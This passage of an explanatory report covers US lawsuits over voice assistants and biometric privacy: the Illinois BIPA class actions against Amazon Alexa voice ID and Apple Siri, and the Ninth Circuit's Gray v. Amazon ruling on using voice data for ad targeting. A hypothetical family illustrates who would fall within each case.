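Amazon denies the allegations. It also argued that two of the three people leading the case had created their voice IDs in 2022, years after the lawsuit began, and so might have knowingly accepted the practice. The court noted that judges disagree on whether a company can use this defence under the Illinois law.

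The judge hasn't decided whether Amazon broke the law. In March 2026, an appeals court refused to review the decision on the group claim, according to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025). Mediation had failed in February, and as of 7 October the two sides had not settled but planned to try again on 29 October.

The Illinois case against Apple makes a broader claim, covering people who used Siri whether or not they set up voice recognition. The plaintiffs argue that, to understand the words, Siri turns every request into numbers that could identify the speaker, according to Pashman Stein Walder Hayden's *Hey Siri, Do You Have My Voiceprint?* (2026). A state court allowed the case to proceed as a class action on 29 January 2026. *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) gives the number of Siri users in Illinois as about 2.6 to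 3.9 million. Apple disputes that the law applies, and its request for a ruling without trial was still pending in February.

If the argument succeeds, a company could need written permission before its assistant processes anyone's speech, including a guest's. The GDPR, by contrast, gives biometric data special protection only when a company uses it to identify someone. A federal court in California has let a similar claim against Meta proceed. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg interprets that decision to mean that voice data may count as a voiceprint if it could identify someone, even if the company never uses it that way.

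If Ruth's family lived in Chicago, only the members with a voice ID would clearly belong to the group suing Amazon. Colin, who never created one, would belong only if Amazon had made a voiceprint of him without enrolment. But the case against Apple could include him if he asked his own iPhone for the weather.

### Whether a court has tested silent personalisation

The closest case is *Gray v. Amazon*, in which two Alexa users sued over the use of voice data for targeted advertising. They argued that Amazon had misled them, invaded their privacy and used their voices commercially without permission. They lost in a lower court and again on appeal, in the Ninth Circuit's *Memorandum* (2024).

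The appeal judges held that Amazon's general privacy notice made it clear enough that the company would use voice data for advertising, so the users had no reasonable expectation of privacy. The judges also rejected the claim about commercial use of the users' voices, because the relevant law stops a company from putting someone's voice in an advertisement but does not stop it from choosing advertisements based on what the person said.

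According to MediaPost's *Court Turns Away Amazon Users In Battle Over Ad Targeting*, the court denied the users' request for a new hearing. The users had objected that no part of the privacy notice said Amazon might use Alexa recordings to target ads, and they warned that the ruling would encourage vague disclosures. Iqbal and colleagues hadn't found any mention of this use in Amazon's policies either. The judges accepted a general statement that an ordinary customer could easily have read without realising it applied to Alexa.

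Amazon had also stated publicly that it didn't use voice recordings for targeted advertising. Those statements didn't help the users, who never claimed to have seen them before buying their devices. Someone who had relied on such a statement might have a stronger case. The ruling isn't binding precedent. It also doesn't establish what Amazon did with anyone's recordings, because the judges had to assume that the users' factual allegations were true.

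A European court might well disagree about the notice, because the EDPB requires consent for advertising profiles and a sentence in a privacy policy isn't consent. But *Gray* concerned advertising, and none of the plaintiffs in these cases based their claim on an assistant changing its answers because of something it had remembered or inferred. Daniel would struggle to bring such a claim in the United States, since he would have to show that Ruth's remark had changed his list of restaurants and that a few extra Thai suggestions had harmed him.
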